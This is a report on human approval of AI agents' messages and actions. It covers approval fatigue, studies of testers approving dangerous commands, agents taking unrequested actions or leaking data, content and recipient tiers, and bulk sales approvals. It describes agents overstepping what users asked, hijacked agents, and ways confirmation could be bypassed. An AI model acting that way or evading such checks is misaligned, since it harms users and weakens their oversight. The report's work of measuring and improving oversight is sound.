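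People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Wolfe's group later found that when targets were rare, people could tell the images apart just as well but were more inclined to answer that nothing was there. By the same logic, an approver who sees one bad email in 100 may need stronger evidence before rejecting it than one who sees bad emails often.

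An email agent that works well meets all these conditions, because its approval cards look alike, its drafts are usually right and its serious mistakes are rare.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

The largest measurement of how people handle an agent's requests appeared in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about its coding agent. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

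Testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic published how often the two disagreed, and the other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

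If either the tester or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The 5% figure rests on just six refusals, but it suggests that people catch few of the commands the check wrongly allows.

The testers also became less careful as they worked, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, part of the decline may come from differences between testers, since someone who clicks through requests quickly will reach the 50th sooner.

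Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, and they did worse as they tired. Removing fatigue completely would raise the catch rate only to about 17% under these conditions.

Anthropic compared these results with ordinary use of Claude Code, where users approve 97% of requests for single actions. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those requests are probably safe and routine. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

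That contrast suggests that people engage more with plans, which appear less often than permission requests, describe the work in plain language and let the user choose an approach. But the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch problems, because someone may reject a safe plan when she wants the work done differently. She is less likely to have an opinion about a routine command.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines 18 interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. These answers are self-reported, and people who click without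 thinking may not remember doing so.

### Whether people take more care with messages

The 13.6% figure may be too low for messages. The testers judged commands, which are harder to read than an email. They were also working on someone else's project and would have faced no consequences for a mistake. A person approving an email in her own name risks embarrassment, a lost client or a legal claim.

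In other ways, the study's task may have been easier than checking real correspondence. Its participants knew someone was watching, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas an email that gives Thursday instead of Tuesday looks normal. In the MedStar simulation, practising physicians missed about two thirds of the errors in draft replies to patients, though the patients were fictitious.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which supported its decision to make the automated check, rather than manual approval, the default. In October it announced that most Claude apps would get the same default, although it said the August data applied specifically to Claude Code. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a developer outside Anthropic, found the result on people plausible and accepted that asking them to click "OK" every few steps would not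 produce safe behavior. He also noted that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of separate results on prompt injection.

The closest direct evidence on messages comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including emails, a taxi booking and a calendar change. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested.

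Yan compared three designs. One group approved or denied every action. In the second, a model allowed eight routine actions and asked about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Three of the unrequested actions involved communication:

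| Unrequested action | Approved: asked about everything | Approved: model chose what to ask | Approved: user's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 37 of 44 | 31 of 31 |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 | 13 of 44 | 15 of 31 |
| Read the user's private messages | 12 of 34 | 19 of 44 | 17 of 23 |
| All seven unrequested actions | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

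The group asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, far more than Anthropic's testers caught. About four in five refused the public post, which suggests that people look more carefully at something that will appear in their name. But nearly everyone approved the phone call. They may not have noticed that they hadn't asked for it, or they may have noticed and considered it helpful, so an approved action in this study is not always a missed error.

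The study could not show much about fatigue. Participants made at most 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, so the actions they needed to catch weren't rare. The study also used no real accounts. The 59.6% figure is therefore better evidence about people who are new to an agent than about people who have used one for months.

Privacy is harder to protect through user approval. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) examined how well people notice when an agent shares too much in messages it sends for them, and concluded that relying on users to check the agent's final action is not enough to prevent privacy risks. Developers seem aware of the danger, at least in principle. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

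No experiment has followed people for weeks as they approved real messages in their own names, only a few of which contained errors. The available figures so far therefore vary widely: about 14% for dangerous commands, a third for errors in simulated medical replies and 60% for everyday actions the user hadn't requested.

### How many bad actions are stopped

An approval step can stop a bad action only if the agent asks and the person refuses. GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 93% of the general cases where it should have. If its users were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of the bad actions they were asked to approve, confirmation would stop about 13% of bad actions (0.93 × 0.136 = 0.126). The other 87% would go ahead, nearly all with the user's approval.

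The result depends mostly on the reviewer:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Stopped if the agent asks 93% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | 5% |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 13% |
| Anthropic's testers early in a session | 17% | 16% |
| Yan's participants, asked about every action | 59.6% | 55% |
| A very attentive user | 98% | 91% |

The last row corresponds to OpenAI's estimate of a 90% reduction in the risk from Operator's mistakes. With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, the reduction would be about a seventh of that.

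Asking for approval more often barely helps when the reviewer is inattentive. If an agent that already asks before 93% of actions asked before all of them, the share stopped would rise only from 12.6% to 13.6%. Its developer would gain far more by improving the review.

These calculations combine results from different agents and tasks, so they show how much attention matters but don't predict the error rate of any one product. They also assume that bad actions are as common among the actions the agent asks about as among the rest.

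### Remedies and the evidence for them

Researchers have tested some remedies on people, but mostly in short studies where bad requests were common:

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Better information on the approval card | Tested on people judging agents' requests |
| Alerts that interrupt the task | Tested on people using agents |
| Fewer requests | Tested in one short simulated day |
| Questions that make people think | Tested on AI-written plans and drafts |
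| Planted errors to keep reviewers alert | Tested in visual search, not on approvals |
| Approval of plans | Rejection rates only, no catch rates |
| Reviewing changes together and undoing them | Tested on computer tasks, without measuring human attention |
| Rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals | Proposed |

Better information has the strongest support, from the approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues. But there was no improvement when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the screen that stated the combined effect, the same number as with a plain log. The researchers recommend repeating the test with rarer violations.

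An accurate approval card also doesn't help a user who no longer sees it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports that AI agents had damaged or leaked files, or could do so. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without asking, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do (some reports had both problems). So a clearer request would not have helped in at least 74 of the 105. People post reports when something goes wrong, so these counts don't show how often careful review prevents harm.

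Interruptions can also help people notice problems. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested warnings on 303 people whose agents an attacker had taken control of. In one scenario, an email agent sent out private information and then deleted the evidence. Fewer than one in ten participants noticed a problem after a general notice at the start, compared with about a quarter when a dialog stopped them at the suspicious output. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact rates. Such a dialog needs software that can recognise suspicious output, and it would become routine if it appeared before every email.

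Another idea is to make the approver answer a question before approving. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes prompts at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) put errors into AI-written plans and drafts for three of five projects, and people generally judged those three less accurately than the other two. The rates at which people accepted flawed work did not differ significantly between some of the prompts designed to make them think. A question about every email would also add to the burden that causes fatigue.

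Approving a plan means fewer decisions and gives people something worth discussing, but the agent can still choose the wrong recipient afterwards. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. The experiment measured preference, and nobody has yet reported whether approving plans helps people catch more bad messages.

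Zhong and colleagues instead move the user's decision to the end. Their software holds an agent's file changes in a separate area, where the user can review them together and keep or discard them. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage on its own. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer user decisions and agents succeeded as often as before. An email agent could similarly collect its drafts for one review. But the researchers still require approval before an agent reads a secret, because nobody can undo a leak, and a delivered email can't be undone either.

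The Anthropic study showed that planted errors measure attention well, but it is less certain whether they also improve it. Wolfe's group found in 2007 that short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep searching well when targets became rare again. A company could try the same with approvals by occasionally giving employees a short series of emails with many errors and showing them what they missed. No published test has done this with agents' messages. Yu and colleagues propose other measures for teams, including rotating reviewers and rechecking work after someone has approved a long series of requests, but have not tested them.

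The most obvious remedy is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks selectively, because routine requests use up attention the user needs for dangerous ones. As a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures, suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a session, and the user catches 17% of bad actions in the first 50 and 5% in the rest. If bad actions are spread evenly, the user catches 11% overall. An agent that asked about only 50 actions would do better if those 50 included more than about 65% of the bad ones (0.11 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 0.65).

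In Yan's experiment, showing people fewer approval requests did not help them block more unrequested actions. When the model reduced the requests from 18 to 10, participants blocked 53.9% of these actions, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who saw every request. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause fatigue.

Standing rules worked worse. They reduced requests to 10.9 on average, but participants blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. They may have trusted the requests more because they had written the rules themselves, but the study can't confirm this because it recorded their decisions only for actions they had chosen to be asked about.

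Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated decisions and offer a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a real preference. An agent that offered a standing permission after 20 quick approvals could turn a user's inattention into a permanent rule. It would be safer to base the offer on messages the user had shown she had read, for instance by catching planted errors among them.

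Reducing the number of requests also requires deciding which actions are risky, and people often disagree about that. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions and reached only moderate agreement, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. One user might let the agent send an email that another would insist on reading first.

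## Choosing which messages need approval

People disagree about which messages an agent can safely send without review, so an agent needs rules before it starts sending. With send tiers, the project manager might let her agent write freely to colleagues, require it to ask before writing to a stranger, and forbid it to post her finances in public. The software must be able to tell which rule applies to each message, and she must be able to remember what she has allowed.

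### Recipient, channel and content

The harm a bad message can do depends mostly on who receives it, where it appears and what it contains.

A colleague who gets a confusing message will usually ask what it means. A known contact at another company may act on it, for example by placing an order at the wrong price. Messages to strangers are even riskier, because the agent may have found the wrong address or taken it from an email that an attacker wrote.

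The channel determines how many people can read the message. A group may include someone the user has forgotten about, and people can copy a public post before the user deletes it.

Content is the hardest of the three to sort. A routine message does little harm if it is wrong. Personal content includes health and home addresses, financial content includes prices and pay, and legal content includes anything that could commit the company or admit fault.

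The project manager could cover nearly all her messages with these rules:

| Recipient | Channel | Content | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Private | Any | Send freely | Nobody new sees it |
| Colleague | Private | Routine | Send freely | Mistakes are cheap to correct |
| Colleague | Private | Personal or financial | Ask | The colleague may have no right to see it |
| Colleagues | Group | Routine | Send freely | Mistakes stay inside the company |
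| Colleagues | Group | Personal or financial | Ask | She may have forgotten who is in the group |
| Known contact | Private | Routine | Send freely | The address has worked before and little depends on the text |
| Known contact | Private | Personal or financial | Ask | The contact may act on a wrong figure |
| Known contacts | Group | Routine, personal or financial | Ask | They may not expect to see one another |
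| Stranger | Private or group | Routine | Ask | The address may be wrong or come from an attacker |
| Stranger | Private or group | Personal or financial | Never send | She can't rely on a stranger to delete it |
| Anyone else | Private or group | Legal | Ask | One sentence can commit the company |
| Everyone | Public post | Routine | Ask | Copies can outlast the post |
| Everyone | Public post | Personal, financial or legal | Never send | The harm may be large and permanent |

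A message that fits two rows gets the stricter rule. For example, the agent has to ask before copying a stranger into a routine note to a colleague. Under "Never send", the agent can still write a draft for the project manager to check and send herself. "Self" should mean the same account, since forwarding a client's file from her work address to her private one takes it out of the company's control.

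### When a question is worth its cost

Whether the agent should ask about a message depends on the chance that it is bad (*e*), the catch rate (*c*), the harm a bad message does (*H*) and the cost of reviewing one message (*r*).

If the agent sends without asking, the expected loss is *eH*. If it asks, the user pays *r* every time and still misses a share 1 − *c* of the bad messages, so the expected loss is *r* + *e*(1 − *c*)*H*. Asking is cheaper when

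*r* + *e*(1 − *c*)*H* < *eH*, which simplifies to *e* × *c* × *H* > *r*.

Suppose 2% of messages are bad (*e*), the user catches half of those (*c*), and a review costs $0.50 (*r*), which is 30 seconds of work at $60 an hour. For a routine note that would do $5 of harm if it were bad (*H*), asking for approval prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $5 = $0.05, a tenth of what the review costs. For a contract email with *H* = $2,000, it prevents an expected loss of $20, or 40 times the cost. The break-even harm is *r*/(*ec*), which is $50 here.

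The break-even point depends heavily on *e*. If one in five messages to new addresses were bad, it would fall to $5, and even a routine note to a stranger would be worth asking about.

The rule doesn't account for good messages that the user wrongly rejects. In the approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants refused about 14% of harmless requests on the best interface. If each such refusal cost $2 in rewriting and delay, asking would cost about $0.27 more per message, and the break-even harm would rise to about $77.

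It also compares asking only with sending freely. For a settlement letter with *H* = $100,000, asking is clearly better than sending freely, but it still leaves an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $1,000, far more than the agent saves by writing the letter. The user should then put the message in the "never send" tier or have the approval card go to a lawyer, who would probably catch more errors.

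Few people can put a dollar figure on the harm a message could do, so in practice *H* is a rough category. People also disagree about whose harm to count. If the agent reveals a colleague's illness, the colleague suffers most of the harm, and the user who chose the settings may suffer none. This gives an employer a reason to set some tiers itself.

### How needless questions weaken the useful ones

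The calculation so far treats *c* as fixed, but attention may decline as requests accumulate. Suppose the agent sends five contract emails and 45 routine notes a day. Asking only about the contract emails prevents $100 of expected loss for $2.50 of review.

Now suppose the agent asks about all 50 messages, and the catch rate falls from 50% to 40%. Asking about the contracts then prevents only $80 in losses, and asking about the notes prevents another $1.80. Review costs $25. The net benefit drops from $97.50 to $56.80, and nearly half of that drop comes from weaker protection of the contracts.

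An extra question therefore has to cover its own cost and the damage it does to the others. If each additional request lowers *c* by a small amount *d*, the agent should ask only when

*e* × *c* × *H* > *r* + *d* × (total expected harm in the other messages it asks about).

The fall to 40% is an assumption. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell by a larger proportion during a session, but Yan's participants did no better with fewer requests.

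A low catch rate also makes the agent ask less often. At 5%, the break-even harm rises from $50 to $500, so the agent would stop asking about a message that could do $300 of harm, because the user probably wouldn't notice a mistake. The message is still no safer, so the user should review messages more carefully or keep ones like this as drafts.

### Settings that apply to a whole tool

The simplest settings in current products can't implement most of the table, because they attach a rule to a tool or action whatever the message contains. By default, the Gmail connector for Claude requires approval to create a label or mark an email as spam, just as it does to reply to someone, according to Engadget. The label and spam requests are needless by the calculation, and a user can remove them by setting the label tools to "Always allow" while leaving the sending tools on "Needs approval". She can't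 use these settings to require approval for a contract but not for a thank-you note.

Developers of plugins for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, decide which actions need confirmation. *Confirmation Prompts in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ridland, 2026) explains that the developer marks these actions in the plugin's definition. Before running a marked action, Copilot shows the user a card with the values it will use, and it proceeds only if the user approves.

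Ridland, a consultant who builds such agents, recommends requiring confirmation for every action that sends a message. In the same article, Ridland warns that users who have to confirm everything stop reading the confirmation cards. This could happen with an agent that sends dozens of routine notes a day and asks for confirmation each time.

A developer can get around this by splitting one tool into two. The first could send only to addresses inside the company and run without approval, while the second could send anywhere but always require approval. The first tool's code would have to reject outside addresses, so that the agent couldn't bypass approval by choosing the wrong tool.

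### Settings that look at the recipient

Software can easily compare addresses, so recipient tiers are fairly simple to build. FastMCP2 Google Workspace Platform's *Gmail Elicitation System Test Suite* documents a community-built Gmail tool that keeps a list of trusted recipients and asks the user to confirm only when an email is going to someone who isn't on it.

The tool's code, published on Glama, a directory of tools for agents, gathers the "To", "CC" and "BCC" addresses before the check. Otherwise, the check would miss an outsider in the "BCC" field. The code also converts "me" into the user's address and recognises trusted groups. A trusted group is a weaker safeguard than a trusted address because its membership can change.

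Google lets administrators decide which messages need approval. Its Workspace Studio lets office workers automate tasks without writing code, and at first it could draft an email but not send one. When Google added sending in August 2026, it also let administrators require confirmation for steps that share data outside the organisation, according to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026). Administrators can also turn off particular types of step.

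On some plans, administrators can also block an automation or require review based on the data it uses and who can see the output. These rules come closest to the table because they can depend on both content and audience.

### Google's rules for outside agents

Administrators also need to block routes that let an agent reach the mailbox without confirmation. Two official ways to connect agents to Gmail, Chat, Drive and Google's other office services became generally available on November 24, 2026. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) lists built-in user confirmations, audit logs and administrator controls among their features. A person has to confirm before an agent sends an email or changes who can open a file, according to GameBusiness.jp's *GmailやDriveを操作するAIは「専用の入り口」経由が必須に* (2026).

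*Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) reports that Google's terms will require AI agents to use its Model Context Protocol servers from February 1, 2027. The terms also forbid developers from disguising an agent as ordinary software. Google's older interface will still work for agents, but slowly, and using it will breach the terms. Google therefore relies partly on its contract with developers, and a dishonest developer could still try to bypass the confirmation.

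The tools were changing that same week. Smith found on November 26 that most developers' agents could write Gmail drafts but not send, reply or forward, because Google reserved those tools for partners, though Claude's connector already offered all three. A day later, Kowalski (2026) reported in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* that Google had added the three tools to its documentation.

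In Smith's comparison, most agents couldn't send email through Gmail but could send messages through Google Chat. A company that wanted its agents only to write drafts would have had to restrict Chat separately.

### Settings that look at the content

Claude Tag, which lets people give Claude tasks in Slack channels, sorts messages by what they contain. It is still in public beta. Anthropic describes what happens when someone in a channel requests a task that needs her own calendar or email. Claude shows her a prompt that nobody else can see, with three choices:

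- With "Allow", Claude posts ordinary results directly and holds anything that looks sensitive until she has reviewed it.
- With "Allow with review", Claude holds every result.
- With "Don't allow", Claude doesn't use her accounts for that request.

She can save either of the first two answers for future tasks in every channel. Saving "Allow" gives broad standing permission, limited mainly by a content check. Whether the prompt appears also depends on the channel, since Claude Tag makes her accounts available without it in a one-to-one conversation with Claude.

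The check looks for content such as passwords, pay, layoffs, customer deals, privileged legal material and health information. An organisation's owner can add topics, such as board meeting notes. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require review of every result that uses members' own accounts, which removes the "Allow" choice.

Anthropic calls the check "a screen, not a guarantee" and recommends "Allow with review" for sensitive topics. The check also doesn't test whether the other people in the channel have the same access as the person who asked. If the project manager asks for a summary of a document that half the channel can't open, and nothing in the summary looks sensitive, Claude may post it to the whole channel.

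An agent posted personal bank balances in Shane Mac's company Slack. Anthropic's examples of sensitive content don't include these, but the list isn't exhaustive, so the check might still have caught the post.

### Predicting what a user would allow

Writing rules takes work, and it didn't help the participants in Yan's experiment. Software could instead learn each user's tiers from past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this for deciding which of a user's data an agent may share with an outside tool, but not for deciding whether an agent may send a particular message.

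In the study, 205 people each made permission decisions for 20 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and work. Participants could share the data always, share it this once, refuse this once or refuse always. In a quarter of the tasks, the agent also asked for data it didn't need.

A language model then predicted each person's answers from their earlier decisions and details such as age group and attitude to privacy. It also received suggestions based on people who had made similar choices.

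| Earlier tasks the model had seen | Accuracy | Refused requests that the model would have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% | 18.7% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

A few examples helped considerably, but the starting accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so a program that always answered "allow" would have been right 69% of the time while sharing everything people wanted to keep private. The last column is therefore more informative than the accuracy. Even with the full history, the model would have allowed about one in seven of the requests that participants refused.

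Wu and colleagues reduced mistakes by having the model decide only when it was confident. Its accuracy then rose to 94.4%, but it left most requests to the user. Out of 100 requests, it would decide about 26, get one or two of those wrong, and ask the user about the other 74.

These results cover only the clearest preferences, because the researchers tested the model on "always" and "never" answers. On average, participants gave such answers for about 45% of the data. The rest were one-time decisions, which may be harder to predict.

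The model was also less accurate with messaging tools (79.3% for Slack and 76.4% for text messages) than with calendars (92.0%). Its accuracy was only 59.1% for payment details, mostly because it refused to share details that the user would have shared. Asking the user in such cases would waste some of her time but wouldn't leak anything.

Accuracy also varied between people, averaging 97.6% for the fifth of users the model predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. People with inconsistent preferences were harder to predict, so a company shouldn't judge a learned permission by average accuracy alone.

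### Whether past approvals show a preference

All these scores measure how well the model copies people's decisions, including careless ones. A model that perfectly copied Anthropic's testers would approve 86% of the dangerous commands. Salerno and colleagues raised the same objection, saying that repeated approvals may come from fatigue.

Wu and colleagues give some support to that objection. They name decision fatigue as one reason people granted too many permissions on older systems such as phones. In their study, 90% of participants shared unneeded data in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. When people wrongly believed a task needed the data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model that learned from those answers would repeat the misunderstanding.

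Fatigue probably had little effect on the study, which took about 18 minutes. The study began with questions about privacy and included a warning with every permission decision. Months of responses to approval cards would probably be a worse guide to what someone wants.

The agent also has more trouble learning which messages need approval once it stops asking. The user can no longer refuse a message before it goes out, so the log won't show whether she disagrees. The agent could occasionally ask about a message it would normally send without approval, to check that the permission still holds.

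Mistakes should also weaken an agent's permission to send messages without asking. When the agent in the study requested data it didn't need, the share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%. An agent that has just sent a client the wrong price should therefore suspend the permissions it has learned and go back to asking for approval.

An agent should probably give a refusal more weight than an approval, because a needless question costs $0.50, while sending a contract email without asking gives up $20 of expected protection. A single refusal should be enough to make the agent ask about similar messages, but it should stop asking only after many approvals, preferably ones where the user edited the text or caught a planted error nearby.

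### Messages in the wrong tier

Tiers work only if the software classifies each message correctly. "Priya can't make Thursday, she's getting her scan results" is a scheduling note, but it also reveals information about a colleague's health. A program that sorts messages by purpose would classify it as routine.

Under the rule for asking, the agent can tolerate little doubt about whether a message is sensitive. Suppose a message is either a routine note with *H* = $5 or a sensitive one with *H* = $2,000. At a break-even harm of $50, the agent should ask once the chance that the message is sensitive exceeds about 2.3% (0.023 × $2,000 + 0.977 × $5 ≈ $51). It should therefore ask even when its classifier gives a 95% probability that the message is routine, since that leaves a 5% chance that it is sensitive. If the classifier is often this uncertain, the agent will still ask most of the questions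 the classifier was meant to avoid.

Trusted recipients create a different problem. The project manager may have Daniel on her trusted list because she writes to him every day. If her agent attaches a rival supplier's quote to an ordinary reply, a check that looks only at the address won't stop it. An attacker who has broken into Daniel's account could also obtain documents by asking for them, without the project manager seeing an approval card. For trusted recipients, the software should therefore skip only the question of whether the address is right, and still check the content.

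Messages that are harmless on their own can also disclose something together. Suppose an agent tells a client on Monday that Anna will miss this week's call. On Wednesday, it asks the client to send invoices to someone other than Anna from now on. On Friday, it says the company will name a new contact next month. Each message is routine, but the client can now guess that Anna is leaving.

Claude Tag's check looks for personnel changes, but Anthropic describes Claude as checking each result before posting it. Three results that pass separately could still reveal a change together. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with real messages.

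To catch it, software would have to compare each new message with what the recipient already knows. The agent could reread the earlier thread, or ask for a review after a certain number of unapproved messages to the same person. Keeping a permanent index of past messages may be difficult, because Google's new terms, according to Smith, let the company limit such indexes of Workspace data to 30 days. Even a complete record of the agent's messages wouldn't show what two clients had told each other.

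## Approving sales and recruiting messages in bulk

Under the project manager's rules, an agent has to ask before it writes to a stranger. Sales and recruiting agents write to strangers all day. A sales manager who spends 20 seconds on each of an agent's 500 draft emails needs about 2.8 hours to read them all. Companies use these agents to save that time, so many products offer batch approval, which lets a person approve many messages at once.

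### From a list of targets to a follow-up

HubSpot's prospecting agent is typical. According to HubSpot's *Set up and use the prospecting agent*, the user writes a "play", which is a set of instructions for one market. The agent then works in steps:

1. It monitors companies for signs that they may want to buy, such as new funding or research into a relevant topic.
2. It suggests people at those companies who fit a description the user has chosen.
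3. It drafts emails to each person from the user's customer records and recent news.
4. It sends the emails from an employee's inbox.
5. It follows up, either in a fixed sequence or by adapting each email to what the recipient has done.

Recruiting agents do much the same with candidates. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant takes a job description, suggests qualifications, searches for people who meet them, explains why each person fits and drafts them a message, according to Brandon Hall Group's *LinkedIn’s Talent Solution*.

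### What one approval covers

HubSpot lets the user choose between "Review emails", which requires her to approve each message, and "Send without review". With the second setting, she approves only the play. She can test the play first by generating sample emails for one contact.

The person who approves the play may not be the sender. HubSpot's agent can send each email from the inbox of the employee responsible for that contact. That employee gets a notification that a draft is waiting if review is on. When review is off, they get only an entry in their activity feed, so an email with a wrong price can go out under their name without their approval.

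In Adobe's Marketo Qualifier, sales representatives decide on each prospect individually. According to Adobe's *Outbound Workflows*, they review the recommended prospect together with the generated emails, and outreach begins only after they approve. The software also warns them if a colleague is already contacting the same prospect, which they couldn't tell from the emails alone.

With Microsoft's Sales Development agent, the user approves a whole campaign. According to Microsoft's documentation, she sets the rules and tone in a chat, uploads a list of prospects and looks at sample emails, for example by asking for a simulation with 10 leads. She then approves a plan and types "Go live", after which the agent "runs autonomously until stopped".

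In a promotional post, JStrauss (2026) of Microsoft writes that this agent "consistently executes your defined playbook at scale". But the documentation labels the agent a preview that isn't meant for production use, and advises users to check weekly that it is following its rules and that its tone is consistent.

Juicebox, a recruiting agent, asks the user to approve a sample of candidates. Its *Getting Started* says the user must approve three profiles in a row, and each rejection brings three new ones. The user then picks a message sequence and the number of people who should get it.

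Three good profiles are weak evidence that the agent chooses well. If 30% of its choices were unsuitable, all three profiles would still be suitable on the first attempt 34% of the time (0.7³). Even if the user's feedback changed nothing, the agent would pass after about three rounds on average. A later guide, PeopleGPT's *Getting Started*, describes a safer method, in which the user reviews a shortlist before the agent contacts anyone and switches to automatic sequences once she trusts its choices.

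LinkedIn apparently requires a person to send InMails, its paid messages to people outside one's network. Greenhouse, which makes recruiting software, says LinkedIn's user agreement forbids sending them automatically, so Greenhouse creates a task reminding the recruiter to send each one. Pin, a competitor of LinkedIn, also describes most InMails as drafted with AI but sent by a person.

One click can send many messages. Pin says a recruiter can send one templated InMail to up to 25 candidates at once. LinkedIn can also draft a different message for each of 25 candidates, according to Recruiting Headlines' *6 Best Practices for Using LinkedIn’s AI-Assisted Messages* (2024). To check those individual drafts, a recruiter has to read all 25, while a templated message needs to be read only once.

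| What the user approves | Example | What the approval leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Every message | HubSpot, "Review emails" | Nothing in the text, if she reads it |
| Each person and a series of emails | Adobe's Marketo Qualifier | Whether later emails still fit when they go out |
| A template | LinkedIn's bulk InMail | Whether the text suits each recipient |
| A sample of people and a message sequence | Juicebox | Everyone outside the sample |
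| An audience and instructions | HubSpot, "Send without review" | Nearly every finished email |
| A whole campaign | Microsoft's Sales Development agent | Nearly every finished email, and people who join the list later |

### What a sample of emails can show

A manager who doesn't have time for 500 emails can read some of them. Suppose a share *p* of the emails is bad. Each email she picks at random is good with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* emails include at least one bad one is

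1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, about ten of the 500 emails are bad. Reading 20 takes her less than seven minutes and gives her a 33% chance of seeing a bad one. For a 95% chance, she has to read 149, which takes 50 minutes. The formula assumes a very large batch, and with exactly ten bad emails among 500, she would need to read only 129.

If she finds nothing wrong, she can use the rule of three to work out how bad the batch might still be. She looks for the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

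(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *p* is roughly 3/*n*. After 20 good emails, the error rate could still be about 15%, or 75 bad emails in the batch. The exact formula gives slightly lower figures for small samples:

| Emails read | Chance of seeing a bad one if 2% are bad | Highest plausible error rate if all are good | Reading time |
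|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% | 20 s |
| 10 | 18% | 26% | 3 min |
| 20 | 33% | 14% | 7 min |
| 25 | 40% | 11% | 8 min |
| 149 | 95% | 2% | 50 min |

So even if a simulation with 10 leads, as in Microsoft's example, shows no errors, a quarter of the emails could still contain errors. HubSpot's test on one contact rules out little more than a mistake that appears in every email.

These figures also assume that the manager notices every error she reads. If she notices only a fraction *c* of them, the formula should use *p* × *c* instead of *p*. If she notices half, reading 20 emails gives her only an 18% chance of finding a bad one, and she needs to read 299 for a 95% chance. That fraction may fall as she reads, since attention declines over a long run of similar requests.

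A sample helps her decide whether to release the batch, but it doesn't correct the emails she hasn't read. If she reads 149 emails, she will see about three of the ten bad ones. If she corrected those three and sent everything, customers would still get about seven bad emails. So when she finds a bad email, she should hold the batch until she knows what caused the error and whether other emails have it too.

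### Shared and individual errors

A reviewer can catch a wrong price in the sales play by reading any one of the emails that quote it. But if the agent invents a fact about one recipient, the error appears only in that recipient's email, and she could read the other 499 without finding it.

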